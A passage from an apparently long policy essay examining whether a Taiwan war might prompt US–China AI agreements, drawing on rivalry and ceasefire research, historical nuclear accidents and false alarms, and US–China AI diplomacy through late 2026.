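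In *The Initiation and Termination of Enduring Rivalries* (1995), Goertz and Diehl proposed that a hostile relationship is stable until something dramatic changes around it. They compared when enduring rivalries began and ended with the dates of five kinds of shock: world wars, transfers of territory, large changes in the distribution of power, civil wars and national independence. They also used event history analysis to estimate how the chance of a rivalry ending in any given year varies with conditions. They concluded that shocks were a "modest necessary condition" for rivalries to start and to end. World wars, civil wars and independence had the strongest effects.

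Most rivalries can end near a shock even if most shocks don't end a rivalry. So the fact that most rivalries end near a shock doesn't show that a war over Taiwan, as a large shock, would probably end the US–China rivalry. The table illustrates this with invented numbers. In both columns, 60 rivalries last 60 years each, and 50 of them end within ten years after a shock. The columns differ only in how often shocks happen, and the ten-year periods after shocks never overlap.

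| | Shocks are common | Shocks are rare |
|---|---|---|
| Shocks during each rivalry | 5 | 1 |
| Rivalries that end within ten years after a shock | 50 of 60 (83%) | 50 of 60 (83%) |
| Shocks followed by an ending within ten years | 50 of 300 (17%) | 50 of 60 (83%) |
| Yearly chance of ending, in the ten years after a shock | 1.7% | 8.3% |
| Yearly chance of ending, at other times | 1.7% | 0.3% |

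In the first column, shocks have no effect. The ten-year periods after them cover 50 of every 60 years, so 83% of rivalries would end in one of those periods by chance. In the second column, the same 83% reflects a 25-fold increase in the yearly chance of an ending. The 83% therefore can't be used as evidence without knowing how common shocks are. Goertz and Diehl count five kinds of shock, including every civil war and transfer of territory that affects a rival, so history probably looks more like the first column than the second. Their event history analysis partly guards against this problem, and they call the remaining effect "modest".

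A Taiwan war also fits their idea of a shock poorly. Most of the shocks they list happen inside one of the rivals or in the world around them, while a US–China war would be between the rivals themselves. In data that define a rivalry by its disputes, such a war is first of all another dispute. Shocks also start rivalries as well as ending them. The Second World War ended the US–Japan rivalry and was followed by the US–Soviet one.

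Bennett (1998), in *Integrating and testing models of rivalry duration*, used a single statistical model of 63 enduring rivalries to test shocks alongside other explanations of how long rivalries last, such as security concerns, democracy and changes of regime. He emphasises domestic politics and how much the disputed issue matters to the two sides. Few issues matter more to Beijing than Taiwan, and that would tend to prolong the rivalry whether the war left either side more or less afraid.

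Ending a rivalry is also much harder than reaching an agreement on AI risk. Washington and Moscow signed the hotline agreement more than 25 years before their rivalry ended. So even if these studies suggested that a war over Taiwan would not end the US–China rivalry, they would not rule out more modest agreements on AI risk.

### Which ceasefires last

If both governments expected a ceasefire to collapse, each would have more to fear from the other's inspectors, as in the earlier worked example on inspection. The ceasefire's durability would therefore affect AI agreements even if its terms never mentioned AI.

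Fortna (2004), in *Peace Time*, studied whether the terms of ceasefires between states since the Second World War affected how long peace lasted. States put more effort into keeping the peace where it is hardest to keep, so a simple comparison can make peacekeepers look useless or even harmful. Once Fortna allowed for how difficult each situation was, strong agreements markedly reduced the risk of another war. Demilitarized zones, peacekeepers, outside guarantees and commissions that resolve disputes can all help. Peacekeepers make surprise attacks harder and stop accidents from growing into a new war, which is roughly what an incident channel is for.

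Most of these tools would be hard to use around Taiwan. The United States and China can each veto a United Nations force, and no third party is strong enough to guarantee a settlement between them. A joint commission to investigate incidents at sea looks much more feasible, and it could also investigate those involving autonomous ships and drones.

Werner and Yuen (2005), in *Making and Keeping Peace*, doubt that such measures are enough. They argue that a ceasefire is at risk whenever one side thinks it could get better terms by fighting again, regardless of the agreement's monitoring provisions. They found that ceasefires reached under third-party pressure were significantly more likely to fail. Ceasefires were more likely to last after wars with consistent battle outcomes, presumably because both sides could see how more fighting would turn out.

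This tendency has some large exceptions. The ceasefire of October 1973 came under American and Soviet pressure, after a war in which the advantage shifted from one side to the other, yet Egypt and Israel have not fought a war since. Williams also criticises Werner and Yuen for measuring an agreement's strength by adding up its provisions, which gives a minor clause as much weight as a demilitarized zone. If this is a poor measure of strength, the study could understate the effect of strong agreements.

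Werner and Yuen's two findings have opposite implications for whether a ceasefire would last after a Taiwan war. Nobody could force a ceasefire on both Washington and Beijing, so both would probably have chosen it. But an inconclusive war, in which China lost much of its fleet and the United States lost its nearby bases, could leave each side convinced that it would do better in another war.

### Whether settling territory helps

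Owsiak built a dataset of international boundary agreements from 1816 to 2001 and found that neighbours were less likely to fight wars or have smaller military disputes once they had settled their borders. It is hard to tell whether the settlements caused this, since neighbours whose relations are already improving find it easier to agree on a border. China and the Soviet Union, for example, restored normal relations before they signed their first modern border treaty in 1991, so the settlement can't have started the improvement.

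Rider and Owsiak (2021), in *An Empirical Evaluation of Borders and Rivalry Termination*, studied how rivals reach such settlements. They found that negotiation and mediation generally make a settlement more likely, but not when the territory contains "power endowments", their term for things that would make its owner stronger. Legal methods generally help whether or not the territory contains them. This pattern fits Powell's argument about promises that nobody can enforce.

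Taiwan has power endowments by almost any standard. It has the chip plants, if they survive, and China's navy could use its ports to reach the open Pacific. Beijing also treats its claim as an internal matter, which makes a legal ruling very unlikely. The comparison with border disputes is loose, since the United States and China share no border and disagree over who governs an island rather than where a border runs. Rider and Owsiak note in *On Dangerous Ground* that China's own border negotiations went very differently with different neighbours, and that the failure of talks with India in 1959 led to patrols, outposts and eventually the Chinese offensive.

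### How often adversaries sign anything

Vaynman, in *Enemies in Agreement*, counts about 225 arms control agreements worldwide since 1713. That is fewer than one a year, and only somewhat more than the number of wars between states. Her broad definition covers the Treaty of Versailles, demilitarized zones and treaties that end wars, as well as limits on weapons. A count of agreements in the years after wars would therefore be high partly because some of the agreements are the peace terms themselves. A Taiwan ceasefire that set up a buffer zone could count as arms control without addressing AI.

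*Dataset on Confidence-Building Measures*, by Bernauer, Brugger and colleagues, covers agreements closer to the lower rungs of the ladder. The researchers took 125 pairs of states that were rivals in or after 1939 and searched for formal agreements between 1945 and 2006 that made military surprise less likely. They found 303, of which 187 were bilateral treaties and the rest were multilateral treaties or international organisations. They graded each from 1 to 5 by how much it demanded of its members. A declaration of peaceful intentions is at level 1. Regular meetings, or reports triggered by a specified event, are at level 3, where a duty to notify AI incidents would go. Arms limits with verification are at level 4. The researchers based the grades on how much an agreement ought to reassure the other side, not on how well it worked.

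These figures give a rough base rate. The dataset covers 5,959 pair-years (one pair of states observed for one year), and the average pair signed a two-state treaty of this kind about once in 32 years, or roughly a 3% chance each year. The United States and China have probably signed them more often than that, at least since 1998. Rates also vary widely around the average, because a few pairs, such as the United States and the Soviet Union, signed many treaties and some of the years come after a rivalry had ended. Unwritten understandings don't count, so the Soviet–Chinese agreement at Beijing airport in 1969 would be missing.

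### What comes before an agreement

*Arms control agreements*, a University of Rochester thesis on treaties from 1816 to 1987, comes closest to testing timing. It compares military spending and serious disputes before and after two types of treaty. "Peace" treaties control the level or quality of weapons, and "war" treaties set humanitarian rules for fighting. Peace treaties tended to follow periods of low tension and falling military spending, while war treaties tended to follow periods of higher tension and rising spending. Both types seemed to hold spending down for about three years, after which military buildups resumed.

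Koubi's *Military Buildups and Arms-Control Agreements* (1994) reached similar results for 1816 to 1992. Agreements that limit arms tended to come when military buildups were already slowing. They did not lower spending beyond the short run, but international conflict became significantly less frequent after them. The two studies cover nearly the same years and probably many of the same treaties, so their similar results are weaker evidence than two independent findings would be.

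Both findings count somewhat against the crisis-as-catalyst argument, at least for the top rung. If limits on weapons usually come in calm periods, the years after a Taiwan war are a bad time to expect limits on frontier models. A rule that humans must control certain weapons decisions resembles the thesis's "war" treaties, and tension seems to be less of an obstacle to those. However, the thesis mostly compares one type of treaty with the other. Finding out whether tension makes a treaty more or less likely would require comparing years with a treaty to years without one. Spending is also ambiguous, because it normally falls from its peak when a large war ends, even if the two sides stay hostile.

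Vaynman's own explanation gives the thesis more support. *Enemies in Agreement* (Vaynman 2014), the dissertation behind the book, tested what led adversaries to reach agreements from 1816 to 2007. After controlling for other causes, it found that changes of leadership and public unrest each made an agreement more likely. Vaynman reasons that a state won't sign an agreement if it is sure its rival will cheat, and that upheaval in the rival makes it less sure. In September 1987, for example, Ronald Reagan's advisers argued in a meeting with him over whether the new Soviet leaders meant to cooperate. Soviet officials had been studying Reagan's troubles at home. The two governments signed the treaty on intermediate-range missiles that December.

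A Taiwan war that caused such upheaval could create an opportunity for an agreement afterwards, even if it frightened no one into caution. But Vaynman expects hostile states in this position to accept an agreement only with intrusive monitoring, which nobody yet has for frontier models, so the upheaval might not lead to an agreement.

Rivalry alone may have little effect on arms control. Peace Research Center Prague's *New research on interstate rivalry and state support for arms control* summarises an article by Tobias Risse, who finds that a rivalry with another major power barely changes a major power's support for arms control. The rivalry increases both the disadvantage of limits on its own weapons and the benefit of limits on its rival's, and the two effects roughly cancel out. However, Risse measured support rather than agreements, and a government can support arms control for decades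 without signing an agreement.

A researcher could run the missing test with existing data. Kreps's *The Institutional Design of Arms Control Agreements* lists the arms control agreements that states have proposed since 1945 and gives the dates of those they signed. The researcher could match such a list to the dates of wars and crises, leave out terms that merely ended the fighting, and compare pairs of rivals who had recently fought with similar pairs who had not. The dates would need checking first. The manual by Bernauer and colleagues gives 1991 for the border agreement that India and China signed in 1993, and a two-year error is large in a test that covers only five years.

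### From averages to one war

No study of this kind can include a long war between two nuclear powers, because there has never been one, and the older datasets consist largely of states without nuclear weapons. Averages can also miss the cases that matter most. *How Rivalries End* describes how analysts and policymakers assumed for most of the Cold War that the division between East and West would last, and how its end surprised nearly everyone.

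At the base rate of 3% a year, the chance of at least one new two-state treaty within five years is about 15%. If a war doubled the yearly rate, the five-year chance would rise to about 28%, and if it halved the rate, the chance would fall to about 8%. In all three cases, the most likely outcome is no treaty. If someone initially thought doubling and halving were equally likely, a treaty within five years should raise their confidence that the war had doubled the rate from 50% to about 78%, while five years without one should lower it only to 44%. The true figures for the United States and China are probably higher, but the agreement would also have to be about AI, which none of these datasets covers.

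## Which accidents and near-misses led to agreements

Governments have also reached agreements after accidents. A war over Taiwan could produce an accident involving AI, and Washington and Beijing might respond to the accident as well as to the war. Some past accidents led to new rules within months, others contributed to rules that came years later, and many led to none. Near-misses, events that could have caused a disaster but did not, have led to new rules less often.

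### Two bomber crashes

In the 1960s the US Air Force kept some nuclear-armed bombers in the air at all times, so that a surprise attack could not destroy them all on the ground. On 17 January 1966 one of these bombers, a B-52, collided with a tanker while refuelling near Palomares, a village in southern Spain. Seven of the eleven airmen died. The conventional explosives in two of the four hydrogen bombs went off on impact and scattered plutonium over farmland. Another bomb fell into the sea, and the search for it lasted until 7 April, according to *The Broken Arrow Project*.

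Two years later a B-52 caught fire over Greenland and crashed on the ice about seven miles from the American air base at Thule, again spreading radioactive debris. Greenland belonged to Denmark, whose foreign minister announced the next day that Greenland had no nuclear weapons and that Denmark's policy against them also covered the airspace. American officials had understood the policy differently. The two governments negotiated for four months and reached a new agreement, as the Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note* recounts.

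The United States also changed its own practice. The day after the Thule crash, the Air Force ordered nuclear weapons off the aircraft on airborne alert, according to Kristensen (2004). The Department of Defense's *Narrative Summaries of Accidents Involving U.S. Nuclear Weapons* attributes the end of the airborne alert that year to the accidents, the alert's cost, and the arrival of missiles that made the bombers less important.

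An agreement with Moscow took much longer. In September 1971, more than three and a half years after Thule, the United States and the Soviet Union promised to notify each other immediately of any unexplained incident that might involve a nuclear detonation and create a risk of war. They also promised to warn each other if their missile-detection systems picked up unidentified objects that posed a similar risk. The agreement has no expiry date and requires no inspections.

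The two crashes probably helped, but they don't explain the timing. The introduction to the U.S. Department of State's *Agreement on Measures to Reduce the Risk of Outbreak of Nuclear War* mentions neither of them. It attributes the agreement to the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT), which began in 1969. Both delegations were worried about accidental war, so they set up one working group on nuclear incidents and another on improving the hotline. Without SALT, the concern about accidents might not have led to an agreement.

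The earlier accidents support this view. The Pentagon lists 23 accidents with American nuclear weapons from 1950 through 1963, including one in 1961 in which a B-52 broke up over North Carolina and two bombs fell from it. None led to an agreement with the Soviet Union. Of the 32 accidents on the full list, only Palomares and Thule spread nuclear material widely, and both happened on an ally's territory, where Washington could not handle the consequences alone.

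### Collisions at sea

As the Soviet navy grew quickly in the 1960s, its ships and aircraft met American ones more often. Ships bumped, aircraft flew dangerously low, and each side practised attacks on the other. The United States proposed talks in March 1968, but the Soviet Union did not accept until November 1970, according to the Federation of American Scientists. After two rounds of talks, the two sides signed the Incidents at Sea Agreement at the Moscow summit of May 1972.

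Washington asked for talks because of the collisions, and Moscow eventually agreed, probably because relations had improved. An article from the U.S. Naval Institute points out that the first round of talks took place in the same week that the two governments announced the summit, and that the second ended days before it. The agreement was one of nearly a dozen that Richard Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev's governments signed at the summit.

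The negotiators also left out issues they could not settle. The Soviets wanted fixed minimum distances between ships and aircraft, which the US Navy opposed. The Soviets dropped this demand in return for a promise that the two sides could discuss distances again later. Washington insisted on excluding encounters between submarines, according to *Incidents‐At‐Sea Treaty, U.S.–Soviet*. The final agreement banned mock attacks and aiming searchlights at the other ship's bridge, and it provided for agreed signals and regular meetings to discuss violations. The new rules held up when the fleets faced each other in the Mediterranean during the Arab–Israeli war of 1973.

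Zhang is more skeptical in *Beyond Competition*, arguing that both governments wanted to reduce incidents only in ways that suited their other military aims, and that the agreement merely changed the form of their confrontation. He may be right, but rival navies that stop pointing guns at each other are less likely to start a war by mistake. An AI agreement that only reduced the risk of accidental war would still be useful.

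Agreements also followed a more deliberate collision. In February 1988 Soviet warships rammed two American ships in the Black Sea to push them out of Soviet waters. The two governments disagreed about when warships could pass through territorial waters, and in September 1989 they published a joint interpretation of the law. That June they had signed the *Agreement on the Prevention of Dangerous Military Activities* (United Nations, 1990), which among other things restricts interference with the other side's command networks. But the Cold War was ending by then, so the ramming may have had little to do with either agreement.

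The 1998 US–China maritime agreement copied the regular meetings in the 1972 US–Soviet agreement but not the signals that let captains explain what they were doing, according to another U.S. Naval Institute article. Those signals were the most practical part of the 1972 agreement.

### Chernobyl

On 26 April 1986 a reactor exploded at the Chernobyl power station in Soviet Ukraine. About 30 people died within months, and many more probably died later from cancer. The Soviet government announced the accident only on 28 April, after workers at a Swedish nuclear plant detected the fallout. Five months after the explosion, governments meeting in Vienna adopted two conventions. One requires a state to notify others of a nuclear accident whose radiation could reach them, and the other sets out how states can ask for help. The Soviet Union, the United States and China were among the first to sign.

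No other scare described here led rivals to a binding agreement so fast. One reason is that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) had already published guidelines on both subjects in 1984 and 1985, so diplomats could turn existing text into treaties, which fits Kingdon's account of policy windows well. Another is that the government responsible wanted an agreement. Mikhail Gorbachev, who had led the Soviet Union for only a year, called for an international warning system in a television speech in May. Foreigners were angry about his government's secrecy, and offering to notify them of future accidents was an easy way to answer the complaint.

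The conventions adopted five months after Chernobyl were modest. They require states to give notice of nuclear accidents, but not those involving weapons, which the nuclear powers said they would report voluntarily. A binding treaty on reactor safety took until 1994, eight years after the accident, and it relies on governments reviewing each other's reports rather than on compulsory inspections. Shared safety practices might be even harder to agree on for AI, because reactor operators were not competing to build a more dangerous reactor.

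### False alarms

On 9 November 1979, screens at the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD), which watches for missile attacks, showed a massive Soviet launch. Someone had fed data from a training exercise into the live system. The false alarm became public almost immediately, and Leonid Brezhnev complained in a letter to President Carter, whose administration rejected the complaint as inaccurate. In June 1980, a faulty computer chip caused two more false alarms.

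The Americans built a separate facility for testing software, but the two governments made no new agreement about false alarms. They had already promised in 1971 to notify each other about unidentified objects, so the obvious remedy formally existed. The Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in December 1979 then damaged relations so badly that even a much more alarming malfunction might not have led to an agreement.

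Soviet equipment also failed. On 26 September 1983, a new satellite system reported five incoming American missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, reasoned that a real attack would involve far more than five and told his superiors it was a false alarm. The system had misread sunlight on clouds as launches. The Soviet Union kept the incident secret until the 1990s, so it could not raise public concern in the United States or lead American diplomats to propose a response.

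A false alarm on 25 January 1995 came closer to producing a working agreement. Russian radar operators saw a Norwegian rocket, launched to study the northern lights, and thought it might be a missile from an American submarine. Aides brought Boris Yeltsin the briefcase used to authorise a nuclear strike. Norway had told Russia about the launch weeks earlier, but the message never reached the radar crews. In 1998 Yeltsin and Bill Clinton agreed to share warnings of missile launches, and in 2000 their governments signed a plan for a joint centre in Moscow, which never opened. The two sides argued over taxes and legal liability, and then over American missile defences.

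The United States and Russia opened a temporary joint center at a base in Colorado because both feared that computers might misread the date at the start of 2000 and show attacks that were not happening. Russia broke off cooperation on the problem in spring 1999 because NATO was bombing Yugoslavia, but it returned that autumn, and Russian officers spent New Year's Eve at the center beside American ones. This is an encouraging example for AI. Both sides blamed the software rather than each other, they had a deadline, and the arrangement ended before anyone had to fund a permanent institution. It is weaker evidence about what would follow a war between the United States and China, because Russia had not been fighting the United States in Yugoslavia.

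On 9 March 2022 India accidentally fired an unarmed cruise missile, which flew more than 100 kilometres into Pakistan and killed nobody. India took two days to admit the mistake, refused Pakistan's request for a joint investigation and later dismissed three officers. The countries' agreements on missile tests and nuclear accidents did not cover unplanned launches or unarmed cruise missiles, and India and Pakistan have not closed that gap. An AI notification agreement could fail in the same way if it covered too narrow a list of events.

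### Able Archer and Ronald Reagan

In November 1983, six weeks after Petrov's alarm, NATO rehearsed the procedures for using nuclear weapons in an exercise called Able Archer. Some Soviet forces went on higher alert. An American intelligence advisory board concluded in 1990 that the United States might have unintentionally put relations with the Soviet Union on a hair trigger. Later historians, including Simon Miles, found little evidence that Soviet leaders expected an attack. The danger may have been small, but the scare may still have influenced Reagan.

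A week after the Able Archer exercise in November 1983, Reagan wrote in his diary that the Soviets were so afraid of attack that someone ought to tell them the Americans had no such plans. In January 1984 he gave a friendlier speech about the Soviet Union. The political scientist Beth Fischer argues that Able Archer helped change his mind. However, that autumn he had also watched a television film about nuclear war that depressed him, and his military had briefed him on its nuclear war plans. He received the most detailed intelligence on Soviet fears only after the speech.

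Reagan and Gorbachev did not sign a major arms agreement until December 1987. If Able Archer contributed, it did so by making Reagan more willing to talk, and he then had to wait for a Soviet leader who was also willing. A frightening AI incident might similarly change an American president's mind without having any visible effect for years.

### Accidents between enemies

People are quicker to assume bad intent when an accident happens during a fight. On 3 July 1988, the American cruiser *Vincennes* was exchanging fire with Iranian gunboats in the Persian Gulf when it shot down Iran Air Flight 655, a scheduled passenger flight to Dubai. All 290 people on board died. The ship's computerised combat system had correctly recorded the aircraft as climbing, but crew members reported that it was descending towards them. Washington called the shooting a tragic mistake, but many Iranians still believe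 it was deliberate.

Two weeks later Iran accepted a United Nations ceasefire in its eight-year war with Iraq. Some historians think the shooting hastened that decision, because Iranian leaders took it to mean that the United States was about to enter the war openly on Iraq's side. The weak international reaction also showed them how isolated they were. But Iran was already losing. Iraq had retaken the Faw peninsula in April and more territory in May and June, and Iraqi missiles had driven many people out of Tehran. Iran's military commander had told the leadership that winning would take years and huge quantities of new weapons. At most, the shooting seems to have sped up a decision that was already close.

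Even if it did, the ceasefire was with Iraq. Iran sued the United States at the International Court of Justice, and under a 1996 settlement the United States paid compensation to the victims' families without accepting legal liability. The two countries made no agreement on incidents at sea. So an accident during a war may help end the fighting without helping to prevent another accident.

In September 1983 the Soviet Union shot down a South Korean airliner that had strayed into its airspace, killing 269 people. Reagan called it a massacre. Within two years, the United States, the Soviet Union and Japan had agreed to connect their air traffic controllers in the North Pacific. In 1984 the members of the UN's aviation agency approved a treaty amendment against using weapons on airliners in flight, which came into force only in 1998. Blame alone does not prevent an agreement. The United States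 and the Soviet Union had embassies, a hotline and shared membership of the aviation agency, whereas the United States and Iran had no diplomatic relations.

In June 2017 Russian military hackers hid the NotPetya malware in an update to Ukrainian accounting software. It wiped computers across Ukraine, then spread beyond its target to companies in dozens of countries, including the Danish shipping firm Maersk and the Russian oil company Rosneft. American officials put the damage at about $10 billion. The US and British governments publicly blamed Russia the following February, and the US imposed sanctions in March.

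Since the malware also hit Russian companies, the two governments might have treated self-spreading code as a shared hazard, like fallout in the 1950s. But Russia denied responsibility, so it could hardly discuss how it had lost control. A 2013 agreement between the United States and Russia to use their existing crisis lines for cyber incidents did not help either. Less than two weeks after the attack, Donald Trump announced that he and Vladimir Putin had discussed a joint cybersecurity unit. He dropped the idea within a day, after fellow Republicans ridiculed it because of Russian interference in the 2016 election.

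War has occasionally exposed a danger that led to stronger verification. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors discovered that Iraq had come close to building a nuclear weapon while the IAEA was regularly inspecting its declared facilities. Baker recounts that this failure drove policymakers to strengthen the inspection system greatly. From 1997, states could accept an additional protocol that gave inspectors more access to undeclared sites. But Iraq had to let the inspectors in because it had lost the war, and most of the countries that later accepted the protocol had not fought in the war. After a war over Taiwan, by contrast, the United States and China would be negotiating limits on each other.

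### Why a lucky escape can reassure people

Relief after a near-miss can make people careless. In *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk* (Dillon and Tinsley, 2008), students, NASA staff and NASA contractors rated a project manager whose decisions had ended in success, a near-miss or failure. They rated the manager about the same after a near-miss as after a success, although only luck had prevented failure. In further experiments, people who knew about a near-miss chose a riskier option than people who did not. Dillon and Tinsley found that those who knew felt safer, even though they had not necessarily lowered their estimate of the probability of failure.

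They and Matthew Cronin later tested the effect with storms. About 100 business students and people with an interest in risk imagined they had bought a house in a hurricane-prone area and had to decide on flood insurance. ASIS International's *Prior Near-Misses Make People Overconfident in Emergency Situations* (2011) reports that one group heard nothing about earlier storms, another heard of a near-miss the previous year, and a third heard of near-misses in each of the past three seasons. People who heard of near-misses chose less insurance, and sometimes none. In a second experiment, they were less willing to evacuate. Newswise's *Disaster Near Misses Can Produce Sense of Security* reports that professional risk experts made the same mistake as the general public.

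An example with invented numbers shows when such reassurance is a mistake. Suppose a country's warning system is either sound, with a 2% chance of a serious false alarm each year, or faulty, with a 20% chance, and its leaders think the two are equally likely. Suppose also that one in ten serious false alarms starts a war.

| What the leaders take from the year | Chance that the system is faulty | Risk of accidental war next year |
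|---|---|---|
| Before the year begins | 50% | 1.1% |
| "There was a serious false alarm, and no war" | 91% | 1.8% |
| "There was no war" | 49.5% | 1.09% |

The leaders in the second row have learned that their system is probably faulty. Those in the third row had the same lucky escape but counted it as another peaceful year, so they feel very slightly safer.

Leaders can reasonably feel safer after an alarm that ends well if they already know how often alarms happen but are unsure how well their officers handle them, because the outcome is evidence that the officers are good. Suppose they think the chance that an alarm leads to war is equally likely to be 10% or 50%, which averages 30%. After one harmless alarm, that average should fall to about 24%. Petrov's decision could reasonably have made his superiors trust their officers more and their satellites less. In a Taiwan war, a commander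 who overruled a faulty AI targeting system might likewise persuade a government that human control works and that it can therefore safely use more AI.

How people describe the event seems to matter a lot. *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making* (Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin, 2012) separates near-misses that people see as disasters that did not happen from those they see as disasters that almost happened. According to the abstract, quoted by Schneier in *The Effects of Near Misses on Risk Decision-Making*, the first kind makes people take more risks and the second encourages precautions. People are more likely to see a near-miss as the second kind if it caused visible damage. This may reconcile the experiments with Cohen's theory, since his frightened leaders had spent days expecting a nuclear war, while the people in the experiments had read a few paragraphs about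 a storm.

Real behaviour does not always match the experiments. Many people evacuated before Hurricane Bertha in 1996, but the storm missed South Carolina. Researchers looked for signs that these people ignored the next storm, Fran, and found that the unnecessary evacuations had played only a minor part in their decisions, according to PreventionWeb. Bertha was a false alarm rather than a lucky escape, but the finding is a reason not to assume that a scare always makes people complacent.

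### What the agreements had in common

The accidents that led to agreements seem to differ from the rest in who knew about them, whom people blamed, who was hurt, and whether a modest remedy was available.

| Event | Who knew | Whom people blamed | Who was hurt | Modest remedy at hand | Agreement between the rivals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Palomares and Thule | The public | The United States | American airmen; allies' land | Yes, a duty to notify | Yes, in 1971 |
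| Collisions at sea | Both navies, later the public | Each other | Both navies' crews at risk | Yes, rules for captains | Yes, in 1972 |
| Korean airliner, 1983 | The public | The Soviet Union | 269 people | Yes, linked controllers | Yes, in 1985 |
| Chernobyl | The public | The Soviet Union | Soviet citizens; fallout abroad | Yes, IAEA guidelines | Yes, in five months |
| NORAD alarms | The public | American equipment | Nobody | Already agreed in 1971 | No |
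| Petrov's alarm | A few Soviet officers | Soviet equipment | Nobody | Not while it was secret | No |
| Norwegian rocket | The public | A lost message | Nobody | Yes, shared warnings | Signed, but never opened |
| Iran Air 655 | The public | The United States | 290 people | Yes, rules for ships and airliners | No |
| NotPetya | The public | Russia | Companies worldwide, some Russian | A crisis line existed | No |
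| Indian missile | The public | India | Nobody | Yes, a wider duty to notify | No |

Secrecy blocks an agreement, but even public events do not always lead to one. Whether an event caused harm is a better guide to whether an agreement followed. Every event that led to a working agreement had killed people, spread radiation or repeatedly put crews in danger, while four of the six that did not lead to one hurt nobody. Harmless warnings therefore seem to be the least persuasive. The two harmful events that produced no working agreement, Iran Air 655 and NotPetya, both happened during hostilities, as would an accident in a Taiwan war.

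Agreements followed both the shooting down of the Korean airliner and Chernobyl, even though people blamed the Soviet Union for them. What the guilty government says afterwards seems to matter more than whether it is blamed. The Soviet Union admitted the Chernobyl accident and offered a remedy, while Russia denied responsibility for NotPetya. A government still at war would have strong reasons to deny that its AI had malfunctioned, because admitting it would reveal a weakness to the enemy.

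A remedy was available in most of the failures as well as the successes, so a remedy alone is not enough. The successes usually also had a forum for negotiation, such as SALT, a summit or the IAEA. If a war over Taiwan ended talks between Washington and Beijing, officials would have to restart them before they could negotiate a response to an accident.

The table makes these explanations look stronger than they are, because anyone filling it in already knows how each case ended. Countries have also reached similar agreements without a scare. In 1988 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to notify each other of all their long-range ballistic missile launches, filling a gap left by earlier agreements, according to Russian Life's *ICBM Launch Agreement* (2009). No particular accident seems to have prompted it.

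After the accidents in the table, rivals agreed to warn each other, to talk and to behave more carefully at sea and in the air, but none of the accidents led them to limit the weapons or technology themselves. An AI accident that followed the same pattern would help with the lower rungs of the ladder but would not affect the race to build stronger models.

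## What AI scares have done to US–China talks so far

The United States and China have already had some AI scares without going to war. Between May 2024 and November 2026, they went from one unproductive meeting to a promised incident channel and a spoken pledge about military decisions. A war would make agreements more likely only if it led the two countries to agree on more than they can in peacetime.

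### From Geneva to Shenzhen

American and Chinese officials held their first meeting devoted to AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024. Biden and Xi had promised the meeting six months earlier, while repairing relations after Beijing suspended talks in 2022. The Americans raised Chinese misuse of AI, and the Chinese objected to American restrictions on China's technology industry. The two sides issued no joint statement and never held a second round.

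In November 2024 Biden and Xi met in Lima and made a statement on human control of nuclear weapons. Both governments included it in their published accounts of the meeting, but neither offered the other a way to check that it was being followed.

Trump returned to office two months later, and his administration showed little interest in the subject. His vice president, JD Vance, told a summit in Paris in February 2025 that he had not come to talk about AI safety. When Trump and Xi met in South Korea that October, they agreed to a trade truce but made no agreement on AI.

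In April 2026 the American company Anthropic announced a model called Mythos. It was so good at finding weaknesses in software that Anthropic gave it only to selected organisations, to let them repair their systems first. Bessent and Jerome Powell, then chairman of the Federal Reserve, called in the heads of large American banks to discuss the danger. The next month Bessent went to Beijing with Trump and said the two countries would set up a protocol for AI safety. According to CNBC's *U.S. can hold AI talks with China* (2026), he added that the two sides could talk because the United States was "in the lead".

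The summit ended with no signed text on AI (Stan, 2026, *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two*). The two governments announced a "constructive relationship of strategic stability", but Liu (2026), in *China and the U.S. agreed to strategic stability in Beijing*, compared their accounts and found that they meant different things by it, with Washington presenting a set of deals and Beijing a doctrine.

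On 20 September, Bessent and the US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, met China's vice premier, He Lifeng, in Manhattan. Bessent proposed that each government tell the other about AI incidents serious enough to affect national security. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that he described this as a channel for communication and nothing like a treaty. The Chinese officials confirmed that they had discussed AI but did not say whether they accepted the proposal. Xi then made a state visit to Washington, and by 26 September both governments had announced the channel and a regular dialogue on AI.

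Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November for about an hour. The next day, Bessent told an American television channel that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions.

### What the two governments put in writing

| Subject | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the dialogue (September) | "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "AI Dialogue" |
| Next round | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
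| Alert line | A channel for "SI incidents" | A channel for "AI incidents" |
| Human control (Shenzhen) | Bessent: no major military operation without a human | Xi: AI should always remain under human control |

The September wording comes from ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), which quotes the White House and the Chinese State Council. The two texts are almost identical except in what they call AI. The White House uses "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term for AI in general, and said both sides had agreed to use it, but the Chinese text doesn't. The difference is harmless while the same officials are in charge. But researchers normally use "superintelligence" for systems far more capable than people, so a later American government could read the text as excluding failures of ordinary AI systems.

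A larger problem is that neither text defines an incident. Berkowitz (2026) notes in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it is unclear what would be serious enough to use the channel or what each side would have to tell the other. A drone that sinks a fishing boat, a model that escapes its developer's control or a wave of AI-assisted bank fraud might or might not qualify. Each government can therefore decide after an event whether it had promised to report it.

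The two sides also agreed in September to sign a memorandum on crisis communication between their militaries, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). The Chinese foreign ministry's one-page statement gave few details. In a clash around Taiwan, this memorandum could matter as much as the AI channel, because the officers who control the weapons would use it.

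The Shenzhen pledge is the vaguest of these commitments. According to AsiaOne, Bessent first said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes. He then said that AI should not be autonomous for "major military actions", and later that no "major military operation" should begin without a human. The first version would cover a drone's choice of each target, while under the last, a general could approve an offensive and leave every later decision to machines.

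Beijing's account doesn't confirm any of these versions. In *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (Xiong, 2026), China's official news agency reports Xi as saying that the two countries should guard against AI's security risks and keep it under human control. The report doesn't mention military decisions. Xi may still have agreed to what Bessent described, since official summaries leave things out. According to Reuters, Trump said only that he and Xi had agreed that guardrails for AI were good. The declaration they issued with Putin that day contains no commitment on AI.

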